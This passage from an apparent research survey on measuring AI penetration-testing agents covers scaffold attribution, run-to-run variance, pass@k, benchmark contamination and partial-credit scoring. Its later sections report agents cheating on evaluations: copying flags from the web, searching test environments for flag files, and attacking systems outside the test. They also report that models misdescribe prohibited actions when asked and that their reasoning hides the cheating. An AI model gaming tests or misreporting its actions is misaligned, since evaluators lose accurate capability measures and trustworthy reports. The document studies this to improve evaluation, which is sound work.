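These results illustrate the attribution problem. Suppose one paper had reported only XBow-Competition's 77 points with DeepSeek-Chat, and a later paper only CTFSOLVER's 106 points with Opus 4.6. Readers could not tell from the two scores alone how much of the 29-point gap came from the agent and how much from the model.

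The missing piece is a run of the old scaffold with the new model. XBow-Competition scores 99 with Opus 4.6, so the gap splits as follows:

- Model part: 99 − 77 = 22 points
- Scaffold part: 106 − 99 = 7 points

A run of the new scaffold with the old model would also do. CTFSOLVER scores 88 with DeepSeek-Chat, which gives a slightly different answer:

- Scaffold part: 88 − 77 = 11 points
- Model part: 106 − 88 = 18 points

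One extra run is therefore enough to split the gap, but the split depends on which run the researchers choose. If they do both possible runs, they can report that the model accounts for 18 to 22 points and the scaffold for 7 to 11, so the model clearly matters more in this example.

Splitting a gap between model and scaffold does not always work this well. If the later paper had used CTFSOLVER with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap would be 7 points, from 77 to 84. Running XBow-Competition with Gemini would suggest that the new model added 17 points and the new scaffold removed 10. Running CTFSOLVER with DeepSeek-Chat would suggest that the new scaffold added 11 points and the new model removed 4. The two estimates conflict because Gemini works much better in XBow-Competition than in CTFSOLVER. CTFSOLVER allows each of its agents only 30 rounds, and Gemini sometimes ran out of rounds when it was close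 to a solution.

In a more extreme case, Wang and colleagues tried to find out why Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so well. They first replaced Claude Code with another agent, OpenInterpreter, and kept the model. Then they went back to Claude Code and replaced Sonnet 4.5 with o4-mini. Neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness in any of the applications. Because changing either the agent or the model removed nearly all of the ability, the original score can't be meaningfully divided between them. Some of the drop may reflect a poor fit between agent and model, because the agents sometimes stopped to wait for human input.

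### Plain coding agents against specialised systems

Dhakal and colleagues used all 104 XBOW tasks to measure how much a specialised scaffold adds to what an ordinary coding agent can do. They tested three ordinary coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each with its default settings, GPT-5 and a spending limit of $0.75 per task. They placed a new random flag in each target so that an agent could not succeed by repeating a flag from its training data.

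Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes through the set. OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. Codex also spent more than twice as much as the others, which tended to give up earlier, so part of its lead came from trying for longer.

The researchers then gave Codex extra instructions about security testing. It solved 64 and 58 tasks with a detailed prompt, and 60 and 68 with a different version. Neither version improved on the default, and both cost more.

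Newer models made a much larger difference. The table shows the results for Codex with its default prompt:

| Model | Limit per task | First pass | Second pass | Average | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 |

GPT-5.5 also had a higher spending limit than GPT-5, but that does not explain the whole improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, while GPT-5 solved 81 across both passes combined.

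Dhakal and colleagues compared these results with the published scores of two specialised systems. MAPTA divides the work among agents that coordinate, carry out and confirm an attack. It scored 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 percentage points above Codex's average with the same model. PentestGPT V2, which adds a memory and a method for searching through possible attacks, scored 85% with GPT-5.2, 5.2 points above Codex.

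Codex scored higher than either specialised system when the researchers counted tasks solved at least once in two passes, but that gives Codex a second chance at every task. The specialised systems scored higher on average, which is the fairer comparison. MAPTA was also cheaper, at about $0.21 per task against $0.27 for Codex.

These leads are less certain than they look. Codex with GPT-5 solved 22 tasks in one pass but not the other, so a difference of a few tasks could easily be chance. PentestGPT V2 leads by only about five tasks, and MAPTA by ten. The researchers did not run either system themselves, and they had to repair about 40 of the tasks before using them, so the two systems may have faced slightly different targets.

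PentestGPT V2 scored 8.1 points higher than MAPTA, but some or all of that difference may come from its newer model, GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5. The same change of model, together with a higher spending limit, raised Codex's average by 12.5 points. If MAPTA gained as much from GPT-5.2, it would score higher than PentestGPT V2. Showing which system is better on the same model would require running MAPTA with GPT-5.2 or PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.

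In both XBOW studies, a plain coding agent with a good model comes close to the best specialised systems, and Peng and colleagues found that it beats most of the others. A developer who claims that a new scaffold improves penetration testing should therefore show that it beats a plain coding agent with the same model and a similar budget.

### Limits of the XBOW comparisons

Both studies cover only web applications, and each task is a small, isolated system with no defender. Unlike experiments with the system Incalmo, they do not test whether an agent can move through a network. A specialised scaffold might help more in a long attack, where the agent has to keep track of several machines and passwords.

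The study by Peng and colleagues also has few tasks, especially hard ones. Four Hard tasks account for 40 of the 130 points, and a lucky success on one attempt at a Hard task is worth five. Each system gets only two attempts per task, so repeating the experiment could easily change the order of systems that are a few points apart.

Using one model for every scaffold is fair in one sense, but that model may suit some scaffolds better than others. GPT-5.2, for example, succeeded in 22 of 44 attempts in XBow-Competition but solved 79.8% of the full set in Codex. The task selections differ, but the logs suggest another cause. XBow-Competition ends an attempt whenever the model replies without using a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after about 20 of the 100 rounds available. DeepSeek-Chat may have similar problems in other scaffolds, which would not show up in a ranking based on that model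 alone. Dhakal and colleagues' choice of models may likewise favour Codex, which OpenAI designed for its own models.

The tasks were public before any of the models in the two XBOW studies came out, so contamination could raise the scores of both plain and specialised agents, even where the flags are new.

The tasks are also becoming too easy to show how much scaffolds add. Codex with GPT-5.5 left eight of the 104 tasks unsolved in each pass, so a perfect specialised system could beat it by at most 7.7 percentage points, which is less than MAPTA's lead with GPT-5.

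## Repeating the same attack many times

When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on the XBOW tasks, it got different results on 22 of them. Two runs are too few to measure this variation well. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured it by repeating one attack 400 times, 100 with each of four language models.

### Four hundred runs against one target

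The target was a cloud server running three deliberately vulnerable services: a practice web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with an easily guessed password, and a file server that anyone could access and that held a file of login details. Every model received the same prompt, which described an authorised penetration test and listed the tools to use and the phases to follow. The scaffold allowed up to 25 steps. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three services.

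| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% confidence interval | Two services | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 18–34% | 36 | 18 | 21 |

These models are small or old by 2026 standards, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the reasons they failed are more useful. Qwen usually failed by declaring the attack finished too soon, in 52 runs, and it gave up within three steps in another 20. GPT-4o-mini stopped too soon in 21 runs and ran out of steps in 23, so a higher step limit could have raised its score from 56 to at most 79. Gemini gave up early in eight runs and ran out of steps in seven.

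Claude's 39 failures all came instead from overload errors on Anthropic's servers, after which the scaffold did not retry the requests. In an earlier draft, Erdem mistook these errors for refusals and reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. He withdrew the claim after checking the logs, which contained no refusals by any model.

Erdem counts the runs interrupted by the outage as failures, so the outage must bias Claude's success rate, although he argues that it does not. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs where the service worked properly, but in only three of the 42 runs with errors. Without the outage, it would probably have finished ahead of Gemini.

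The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Erdem intended to run every model at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), but Claude ran at 1.0 by mistake. The scaffold also gave qwen the full record of each run, but gave the other models only the initial instructions and the last ten messages.

The definition of success was also lenient. For the web shop, a scanning tool only had to report the weakness, and for the file server, the agent only had to list the file of login details. Gemini went on to read the login details in 2% of runs, compared with 60% for qwen. Gemini had the most full successes, but it would have come last if Erdem had required this step.

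He compared the models with chi-squared tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Because he made 37 comparisons, one or two would probably have looked significant by chance, so he used a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. Gemini found the SQL injection in 92% of runs and qwen in 44%, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. But Gemini's lead over GPT-4o-mini in guessing the login password, 92% against 83%, was not significant even with 100 runs each.

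### Differences between models and between runs

When agents repeated the same scenario in this study, success rates ranged from 25% for qwen to 85% for Gemini. In their survey, He and colleagues cite this range as evidence of "evaluation variance" and conclude that single runs are unreliable. But the range shows how much the models differed from one another, and a perfectly reliable test could produce the same result.

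If we pick two of a model's 100 runs at random, the chance that one succeeded and the other failed is 26% for Gemini, 38% for qwen, 48% for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude's variation is mostly due to the outage.

Among the three models without an outage, about three quarters of the variation in results is between runs of the same model, and the rest is between models. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single result, counted as one for success and zero for failure, is p(1 − p). This averages 0.187 for the three models, while the variance across all 300 of their runs is 0.247.

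He et al. are therefore right to distrust single runs, although the range they cite does not show that single runs are unreliable. With one run each, Gemini would beat GPT-4o-mini only 37% of the time, tie 54% of the time, and lose 8% of the time.

Runs with the same result can also take different routes. GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of the attack in 98 different orders across its 100 runs, compared with 48 for Gemini.

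### An earlier check with ten runs

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) had already tested consistency on a much smaller scale in *AUTOPENBENCH*. They ran a GPT-4o agent ten times on each of two tasks. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, the starting number for random choices, to make the model as predictable as possible.

In the easy task, the agent had to log in to a machine and use an account that already had permission to act as administrator. It succeeded in all ten runs, but getting into the machine alone took between 2 and 14 steps. In the harder task, the agent had to exploit a badly configured scheduled job that ran with administrator rights. It got into the machine in every run, but exploited the job in only 40% of them.

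Strangely, the paper reports that the agent detected this fault in only 30% of runs but exploited it in more. This may be a misprint, or the agent may have exploited the fault in one run without a recognisable detection step. The language model that AutoPenBench uses to judge which milestones an agent has reached could also have made a mistake.

In the benchmark's main results, the agent found this fault but failed to exploit it. It could easily have succeeded in a different run, which would have raised its score from 21% to 24%, the same as Pentest-R1's.

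### What happens when retries are free

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt, its pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For qwen, with p = 0.25, pass@5 is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. For Gemini, with p = 0.85, it is 1 − 0.15^5, or almost 100%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points with one attempt to 24 with five. The chance of succeeding in all five attempts is p^5.

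| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | almost 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |

Pass@k is the right measure of danger when an attacker can retry without being noticed. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program can test attacks on their own copy for weeks, and needs only one to work. For this kind of attacker, qwen's low success rate would mainly raise the cost of finding a working attack rather than prevent it.

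The chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts is the wrong measure when a failed attempt raises an alarm, locks an account or damages the target. If the first failure ends the attack, only the success rate on a single attempt matters. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that often fails and can crash the target machine. Tests usually don't capture such effects, because testers restore the target before each attempt.

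Many real situations lie in between. If the attacker has probability d of being caught after each failure, and otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)). With d = 0.5, this is 40% for qwen and 92% for Gemini. A test without a defender doesn't measure d, so we can't tell from its score which of these situations applies.

Repetition is also useful to a company that hires a penetration tester, because different runs may find different weaknesses. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) recommends merging the findings of several runs, removing duplicates and scoring the result as one campaign. An agent with mediocre individual runs can then be more useful than one that finds the same weaknesses every time. The paper recommends reporting the score of each run as well, since the merged score doesn't show how much work was needed.

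The formula for pass@k is valid only if the attempts are independent, and they aren't always. Claude's overall success rate of 61% would give a pass@5 of 99%, but the server errors came in clusters, so someone who retried five times during the outage might have failed every time. Claude found the SQL injection in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. Erdem also found that a scanning tool kept results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs did not start completely fresh. He estimates that this saved each run at most 30 seconds.

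The formula also doesn't work on an average over tasks of different difficulty. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of a general-purpose agent, not a hacking agent, on 87 tasks. Putting the agent's average pass rate of 19.3% into the formula gives a pass@5 of 66%, but the agent passed only 24 tasks (28%) at least once. It passed 12 of these in every run and never passed the remaining 63 tasks, so repeated attempts made no difference on most tasks.

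### What ten runs can and cannot show

An agent that succeeds in three runs out of ten has a measured success rate of 30%, but its true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Erdem uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. For a measured rate r in n runs, the interval is:

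(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three successes in ten, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, the interval is about 31% to 83%. The second agent succeeded twice as often, but the intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence that it is better. If the two agents were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

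Even the ten successes in ten runs on AutoPenBench's easy task are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The four successes in ten runs on the harder task are compatible with any rate from 17% to 69%.

The same problem affects how researchers choose models. Gioacchini and colleagues compared six models on the easy task with five runs each. GPT-4o succeeded five times, GPT-4-turbo twice, and the others never. The gap between five and none is convincing, but the gap between five and two could be chance. GPT-4o-mini failed every run because it did not produce the output format that the agent required, though it completed 55% of the intermediate steps on average. More runs would have measured its failure rate more precisely, but would not have shown what it could do with a different scaffold.

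The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs roughly this many runs:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 30% and 60%, this gives about 40 runs per agent. If each agent had 50 runs and the measured rates stayed the same, the confidence intervals would be 19–44% and 46–72%, which no longer overlap. For rates of 50% and 60%, each agent would need about 385 runs.

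Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, which is enough to detect large differences such as 75% against 35%, and closer to 100 runs for medium differences. Happe and Cito recommend only five. Five runs can show that an agent's results vary, but they can rarely show which of two similar agents is better.

### One target or many

Erdem's 100 runs per model measure success on one server. The interval of 77–91% for Gemini estimates how often it would succeed in further attacks on that server, not on a server with other weaknesses. In AutoPenBench, one agent exploited one machine in every run and another machine in fewer than half, a difference that more runs on the first machine would not have revealed.

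More runs and more targets reduce different kinds of error. If B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task, the variance of an average over T tasks with r runs each is:

B/T + W/(T × r)

Adding runs reduces only the second part. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, B was 0.143 and W was 0.040 for one agent. With these values, the typical error in estimating the agent's general ability would be about nine times as large after running one task 100 times as after running 100 different tasks once each. The values come from a different kind of work, and the calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the agent will face. The tasks in hacking benchmarks are seldom chosen that way, so even a large benchmark may miss important kinds of target.

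Running many tasks once each can give a fairly stable average while leaving the results of individual tasks uncertain. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of programming agents, the overall score across five repeats with the same model averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

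The stable average may be enough for a company that wants to rank agents. But a government that wants to know whether a model can carry out one particularly dangerous attack needs repeated runs of that attack, because a single failure would be falsely reassuring if the agent succeeds 40% of the time.

### The cost of repetition

Erdem could do 400 runs because his target was small and his models were cheap. He collected all of them within 60 hours. Longer attacks are harder to repeat. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve AISI's Zero Energy range, so 100 runs at that speed would take almost six months if AISI ran them one after another. Running them at the same time would be faster, but each run would need its own copy of the network.

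Benchmarks with many tasks are also expensive to repeat. Dhakal and colleagues capped spending at $5 per task when they ran GPT-5.5 on the 104 XBOW tasks. At that cap, running the full set thirty times could cost up to $15,600 for one agent, and comparing several scaffolds and models would multiply that amount.

Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, accept that realistic studies will often have too few runs for firm statistical conclusions. They recommend reporting the average, the standard deviation and the size of any difference along with a significance test. They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that two agents are equally good. If a developer removes one part of a scaffold, repeats the test three times and sees no clear change, the part may be useless, or three runs may be too few to show its effect.

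## Old public tasks against unreleased ones

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but not more valid if the agent already has the answers. Most CTF benchmarks consist of tasks from past competitions, and players often publish writeups of their solutions afterwards. The model may have learned a writeup in training (contamination), or the agent may find one during the test (answer retrieval).

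### Remembering an answer and looking it up

Suppose a task hides its flag in an encrypted file, and a writeup explains which mistake makes the encryption breakable. A model trained on the writeup may have memorized the flag or only the mistake, which can be enough because finding the mistake is often the hard part. An agent with web access can find the writeup by searching for the task's name. Either way, the score rises although the agent is no better at finding flaws that nobody has described.

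Answer retrieval leaves a search or a download in the log, and testers can prevent it by cutting off the internet. Contamination is harder to detect, because a model that reproduces a trick from its training data behaves much like an expert who spots it quickly. New flags, like those in the experiment by Dhakal and colleagues, make a memorized or copied flag useless, but the model can still use a memorized or copied method. Unreleased tasks protect against both retrieval and contamination, though Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that training on the general format of CTF tasks raises models' scores even on tasks they have never seen.

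Terms vary between publications. CAISI uses "solution contamination" when a model looks up the answer during the test, which this report calls answer retrieval.

An agent in a CVE test may reasonably search for published attacks on a known flaw, because a real attacker can do the same. But companies' networks don't come with writeups of how to break into them.

### Agents in live competitions

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in competitions that were still in progress, when no writeups existed. These competitions provide plenty of new tasks. CTFtime, a website that tracks them, listed 192 online events between January and August 2025.

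When several agents enter a competition, giving each its own account fills the scoreboard with extra teams. But if they share an account, the first agent to solve a task marks it as solved for the rest. CTFusion therefore places a program between the agents and the competition server. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each task. It checks later answers itself, so the scoreboard shows a single team while every agent starts each task from scratch.

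The researchers entered two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, in five competitions in July and August 2025, each with three models. They also ran both scaffolds on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Each agent had three attempts per task and could spend about $3 on each.

| Model | Scaffold | Old tasks | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.44% | 9.66% |
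| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.44% | 5.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.22% | 6.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.78% | 5.68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.22% | 5.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.56% | 5.11% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

The agents' live scores look poor, but many human teams also solve very little. In CubeCTF, one of the competitions, only 375 of 1,059 teams solved any task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 90th there with D-CIPHER but solved nothing with EnIGMA.

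The results on the old tasks also cast doubt on the ranking of the two scaffolds. D-CIPHER was ahead in the scores that He and colleagues collected, but when Lee and colleagues gave both scaffolds the same models and the same spending limit, EnIGMA scored 16.3% and D-CIPHER 12.6%. EnIGMA's lead may be partly due to more dependable software, because 39% of D-CIPHER's failed attempts ended when a program stalled, compared with 21% of EnIGMA's.

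### Why the live scores were lower

Every combination of model and scaffold scored at least twice as high on the old tasks as on the unreleased ones, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination is a plausible explanation, because all three models have training data from 2024 or later, when writeups of many of the old tasks were already online.

But the live tasks may have been harder, which would lower the scores even without contamination. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions using CTFtime's weights, which reflect participation, results and community votes. The average weight was 31.64 for the old competitions and 39.64 for the live ones. The researchers call these broadly comparable, but the difference points towards harder live tasks. The weights are also crude, because each describes a whole competition rather than its individual tasks. Lee and colleagues accept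 that they cannot separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty.

A better test would compare tasks from the same series of competitions published before and after a model's training cutoff. A sudden drop in the model's success rate at the cutoff would be strong evidence of contamination, especially if human teams found the newer tasks no harder. The old tasks in this experiment can't provide this comparison because they all predate the models' training cutoffs.

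### What happened when an agent could search the web

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old tasks. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a writeup to solve the task in the other eight. In one case, the agent installed a software package that the makers of NYU CTF Bench distribute to help researchers run the benchmark, and read the flag from it.

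The higher success rate corresponds to 62 extra successes across the three models, so the 71 cases could explain all of the improvement. But subtracting them from the total would not give a reliable corrected score, because the agent might have solved some of these tasks without cheating. It also had three attempts at each task, so several cases may involve the same task.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how often agents cheat on their own initiative, because the prompt required the agent to begin with a web search. One version specified a search for "techniques and solutions" for that type of task. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that human players usually start with a search too. But players in a live competition can find only general techniques, because nobody has published the solution yet.

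A search for general techniques can be legitimate. On one task, the agent read introductory material about common software weaknesses and then found the flaw by examining the program. D-CIPHER also solved this task without web search, so the search was not essential.

### An instruction to forget

Lee and colleagues tried to measure contamination more directly by telling D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". They ran this test only with GPT-4.1 and Gemini, without the search tool. The agents solved 49 of 360 tasks (13.6%) without the instruction and 35 (9.7%) with it, a relative drop of 29%.

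This is weak evidence. Telling a model not to use what it has learned doesn't remove that knowledge, so some contamination may remain. The instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using ordinary security knowledge, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to contamination. The drop may also be due to chance, which would produce a difference of this size about 10% of the time if all the results were independent.

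In their survey, He and colleagues mix up the two experiments. In the 71 cases, agents found the answers on the web during the test, but the survey describes this as memorisation, in which agents recalled flags from training data. The 29% drop comes from the experiment with the instruction, but the survey presents it as the effect of removing the 71 cases. Lee and colleagues did not recalculate any score without those cases. One caption in the survey also gives the drop as 29 percentage points, which is impossible because the original success rate was 13.6%.

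The 71 cases document answer retrieval rather than contamination, and *CTFusion* provides only indirect evidence of contamination. The survey's warning about contamination may still be right.

### Tasks that do not work

Before running the old tasks, Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 210 in NYU CTF Bench appeared faulty. Nine lacked the files needed to set up the target, seven relied on network addresses that no longer worked or were never public, and five lacked other essential files. The other five had oddities, such as fake flags, that the researchers judged deliberate.

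According to their detailed list, they rebuilt ten tasks and could not repair 11, but the accompanying text implies that they rebuilt 11 and could not repair ten. The experiment's total of 180 tasks is also puzzling. They set aside four tasks used to develop CTFusion, so also removing the 11 they could not repair should have left 195. Removing all 26 would leave 180.

A broken task lowers the score of every agent that works honestly. With 11 impossible tasks out of 210, a perfect agent could reach only about 95%. That limit hardly affects agents that solve 15% of the tasks, but it could hide differences between the strongest ones.

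Other faults raise scores by letting agents reach their goals without the intended attack. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major repairs to the benchmark, meant to prevent this, lowered success rates.

### Newer models with web access

The models in *CTFusion* date from 2024 and 2025. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company dreadnode studied answer retrieval in 22 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave each model web access and one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, then repeated the test with two different warnings against cheating. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked the logs.

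| Warning | Tasks passed | Passed with no sign of cheating | Passed with signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 of 506 | 132 | 78 |
| Solve the task legitimately | 204 of 483 | 174 | 30 |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 185 of 506 | 174 | 11 |

The second row has fewer attempts because the researchers excluded one model that had stopped almost immediately on most tasks.

Without a warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and every model tried it except DeepSeek-R1, which didn't solve any tasks in that condition. Most of the cheating was web searches for the answer, but some agents searched their test environment for files containing the flag. The stronger warning greatly reduced the web searches, but searches of the test environment rose from 15 runs to 20.

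Kouremetis and colleagues counted a run as cheating if the agent searched for the competition by name, even if it found nothing useful and later solved the task itself. The 37.1% can therefore include tasks that the agents would have solved without cheating. Counting these runs is useful for studying how agents behave, but it can exaggerate how much cheating raises a score.

An earlier check by CAISI found far less cheating on Cybench, where at least 0.3% of logs contained a success due to cheating. CAISI identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. By comparison, *Every Model Cheats* found 78 suspicious passes in 506 runs, or 15.4%. The newer models in that test may cheat more, but the test also gave them convenient web tools and used a broader definition of cheating.

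AISI found cheating on its own hacking tests as well. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. All the models analysed cheated, sometimes by attacking systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include unsuccessful attempts, and AISI considers them lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

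Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked about prohibited actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models write while working was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of its cheating cases. AISI therefore has people review the logs before it publishes capability results.

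Cutting off the internet would prevent web searches, but it could make an agent look weaker than it would be in a real attack. AISI has left internet access on in some tests because a human attacker would have it. Testers who do this need another way to tell ordinary research from looking up the answer, such as recording which pages the agent read before it found the solution.

### How to count a run that cheats

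Once testers have found the cheating runs, they still have to decide how to score them. They can count the runs as failures, leave them out, or accept the results as they are. The choice can change a score enormously, as the results from *Every Model Cheats* without a warning illustrate:

| Treatment of cheating runs | All 22 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 26.1% | 8.7% | 34.8% |
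| Leave out | 38.9% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Accept the results as they are | 41.5% | 43.5% | 82.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated, or tried to, on 15 of the 23 tasks and solved the other eight. Leaving out the cheating runs therefore gives it a perfect score. The eight remaining tasks may have been the easiest, since an agent has less reason to look for an answer when it can see how to solve the task.

Counting cheating as failure can instead understate an agent's ability, because an agent that looks up an answer might have been able to find it unaided. With the milder warning, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 tasks without any sign of cheating, compared with eight without a warning. GPT-5.4 went from two to nine. Both increases are larger than the differences of up to four tasks that Kouremetis and colleagues estimate could be due to chance.

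Counting cheating runs as failures could therefore falsely reassure a government that wants to know how dangerous a model is. Running the task again with the shortcut blocked is better than any of the three scoring rules, as long as the testers don't also block tools that a real attacker would use. Even a run without signs of cheating may reflect contamination, because the Cybench tasks in this experiment came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024.

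A measurement by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how serious the problem can become. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, not hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
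| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because a strong model's estimate depends heavily on its results on the longest tasks. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no results for several of these tasks. Counting the runs as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range that the test can measure reliably. METR normally counts them as failures, but it does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

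The confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty about how METR should score cheating. The interval for the first estimate ends at 40 hours, well below the second estimate of 71 hours.

### Recent models on new tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the *CTFusion* comparison with models released in 2026, so the low live scores of GPT-4.1 and the other older models are a poor guide to what current models could do.

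The best live result in the survey by He and colleagues comes from STRIATUM-CTF, a 2026 system that checks each command before running it. It solved 86.7% of 15 tasks its developers chose, then finished first among 22 teams in a university competition, which suggests that its skills carried over to new tasks. But the win depended on the strength of the other teams, and does not show how the system would score in harder events.

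*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) also reports that leading agents have solved several kinds of task in live competitions. These observations show that an agent succeeded at least once, but they don't measure how often agents fail. The same paper describes a February 2026 AISI evaluation in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard tasks and a substantial share of the hardest ones. Some of the tasks came from public sets, so contamination could have raised the scores.

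OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on recent V8 flaws is less prone to contamination than an old benchmark, but it measures attacks on one browser component rather than CTF skills in general. Live competitions cover a wider range of tasks, but each takes place only once. *CTFusion* could not repeat its live runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals, and an agent tested next year will face different tasks. Lee and colleagues recommend relying mainly on live tests and using fixed benchmarks as a supplement. Researchers could compare agents from different years by running both in the same competition, if the older agent's model is still available. Lee and colleagues had lost access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the time they tested the instruction against using prior knowledge.

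## Scoring an attack stage by stage

Live competitions solve the problem of published answers, but they still score each task as pass or fail. This loses little information about a short puzzle, but much more about a long attack. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of giving partial credit, which can produce very different scores for the same agent.

### One attack under four scoring methods

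Suppose an agent has to read a protected file on a company's web server, and the testers divide the attack into six stages. The agent finds the server and identifies its software, but overlooks a known flaw in that software. It logs in anyway by guessing an employee's weak password. It can't gain administrator rights, so it never reads the file.

The testers also run each of the six stages as a separate test, which starts from the correct result of the stage before. The agent writes a working attack when they tell it about the flaw, and it reads the file when they give it administrator rights.

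| Stage | Milestones: completed in the full attack | Cascade: completed with all earlier stages | Separate test with correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identify its software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find a flaw in the software | No | No | No |
| Get access to the server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Become administrator | No | No | No |
| Read the protected file | No | No | Yes |
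| Score | 50% | 33% | 67% |

Binary scoring gives the agent zero because it didn't read the file. Milestone scoring gives a point for every stage the agent completed, even if it skipped an earlier one. In a cascade, a stage counts only if the agent completed every earlier stage, so the login with the guessed password earns nothing.

The separate tests give the highest score because the testers correct the agent's mistakes between stages. These tests show which skills the agent has when somebody else does the rest of the work. A reader who saw only the 67% score might think the agent was close to success, although it failed two essential stages.

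### Milestones in AutoPenBench

Gioacchini and colleagues wrote two sets of milestones for each of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks. Command milestones are particular actions, and stage milestones group these actions into phases, such as discovery, infiltration and exploitation. The easiest access-control task has eight command milestones: finding the machine, identifying its login service, obtaining a password, logging in, noticing that the account can act as administrator, using that permission, reading the flag and submitting it. The agent's progress rate is the share of command milestones it reaches.

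The researchers compared an agent working alone with one that had a human guide:

| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with human help |
|---|---|---|
| 22 artificial tasks | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
| 11 real vulnerabilities | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
| All 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |
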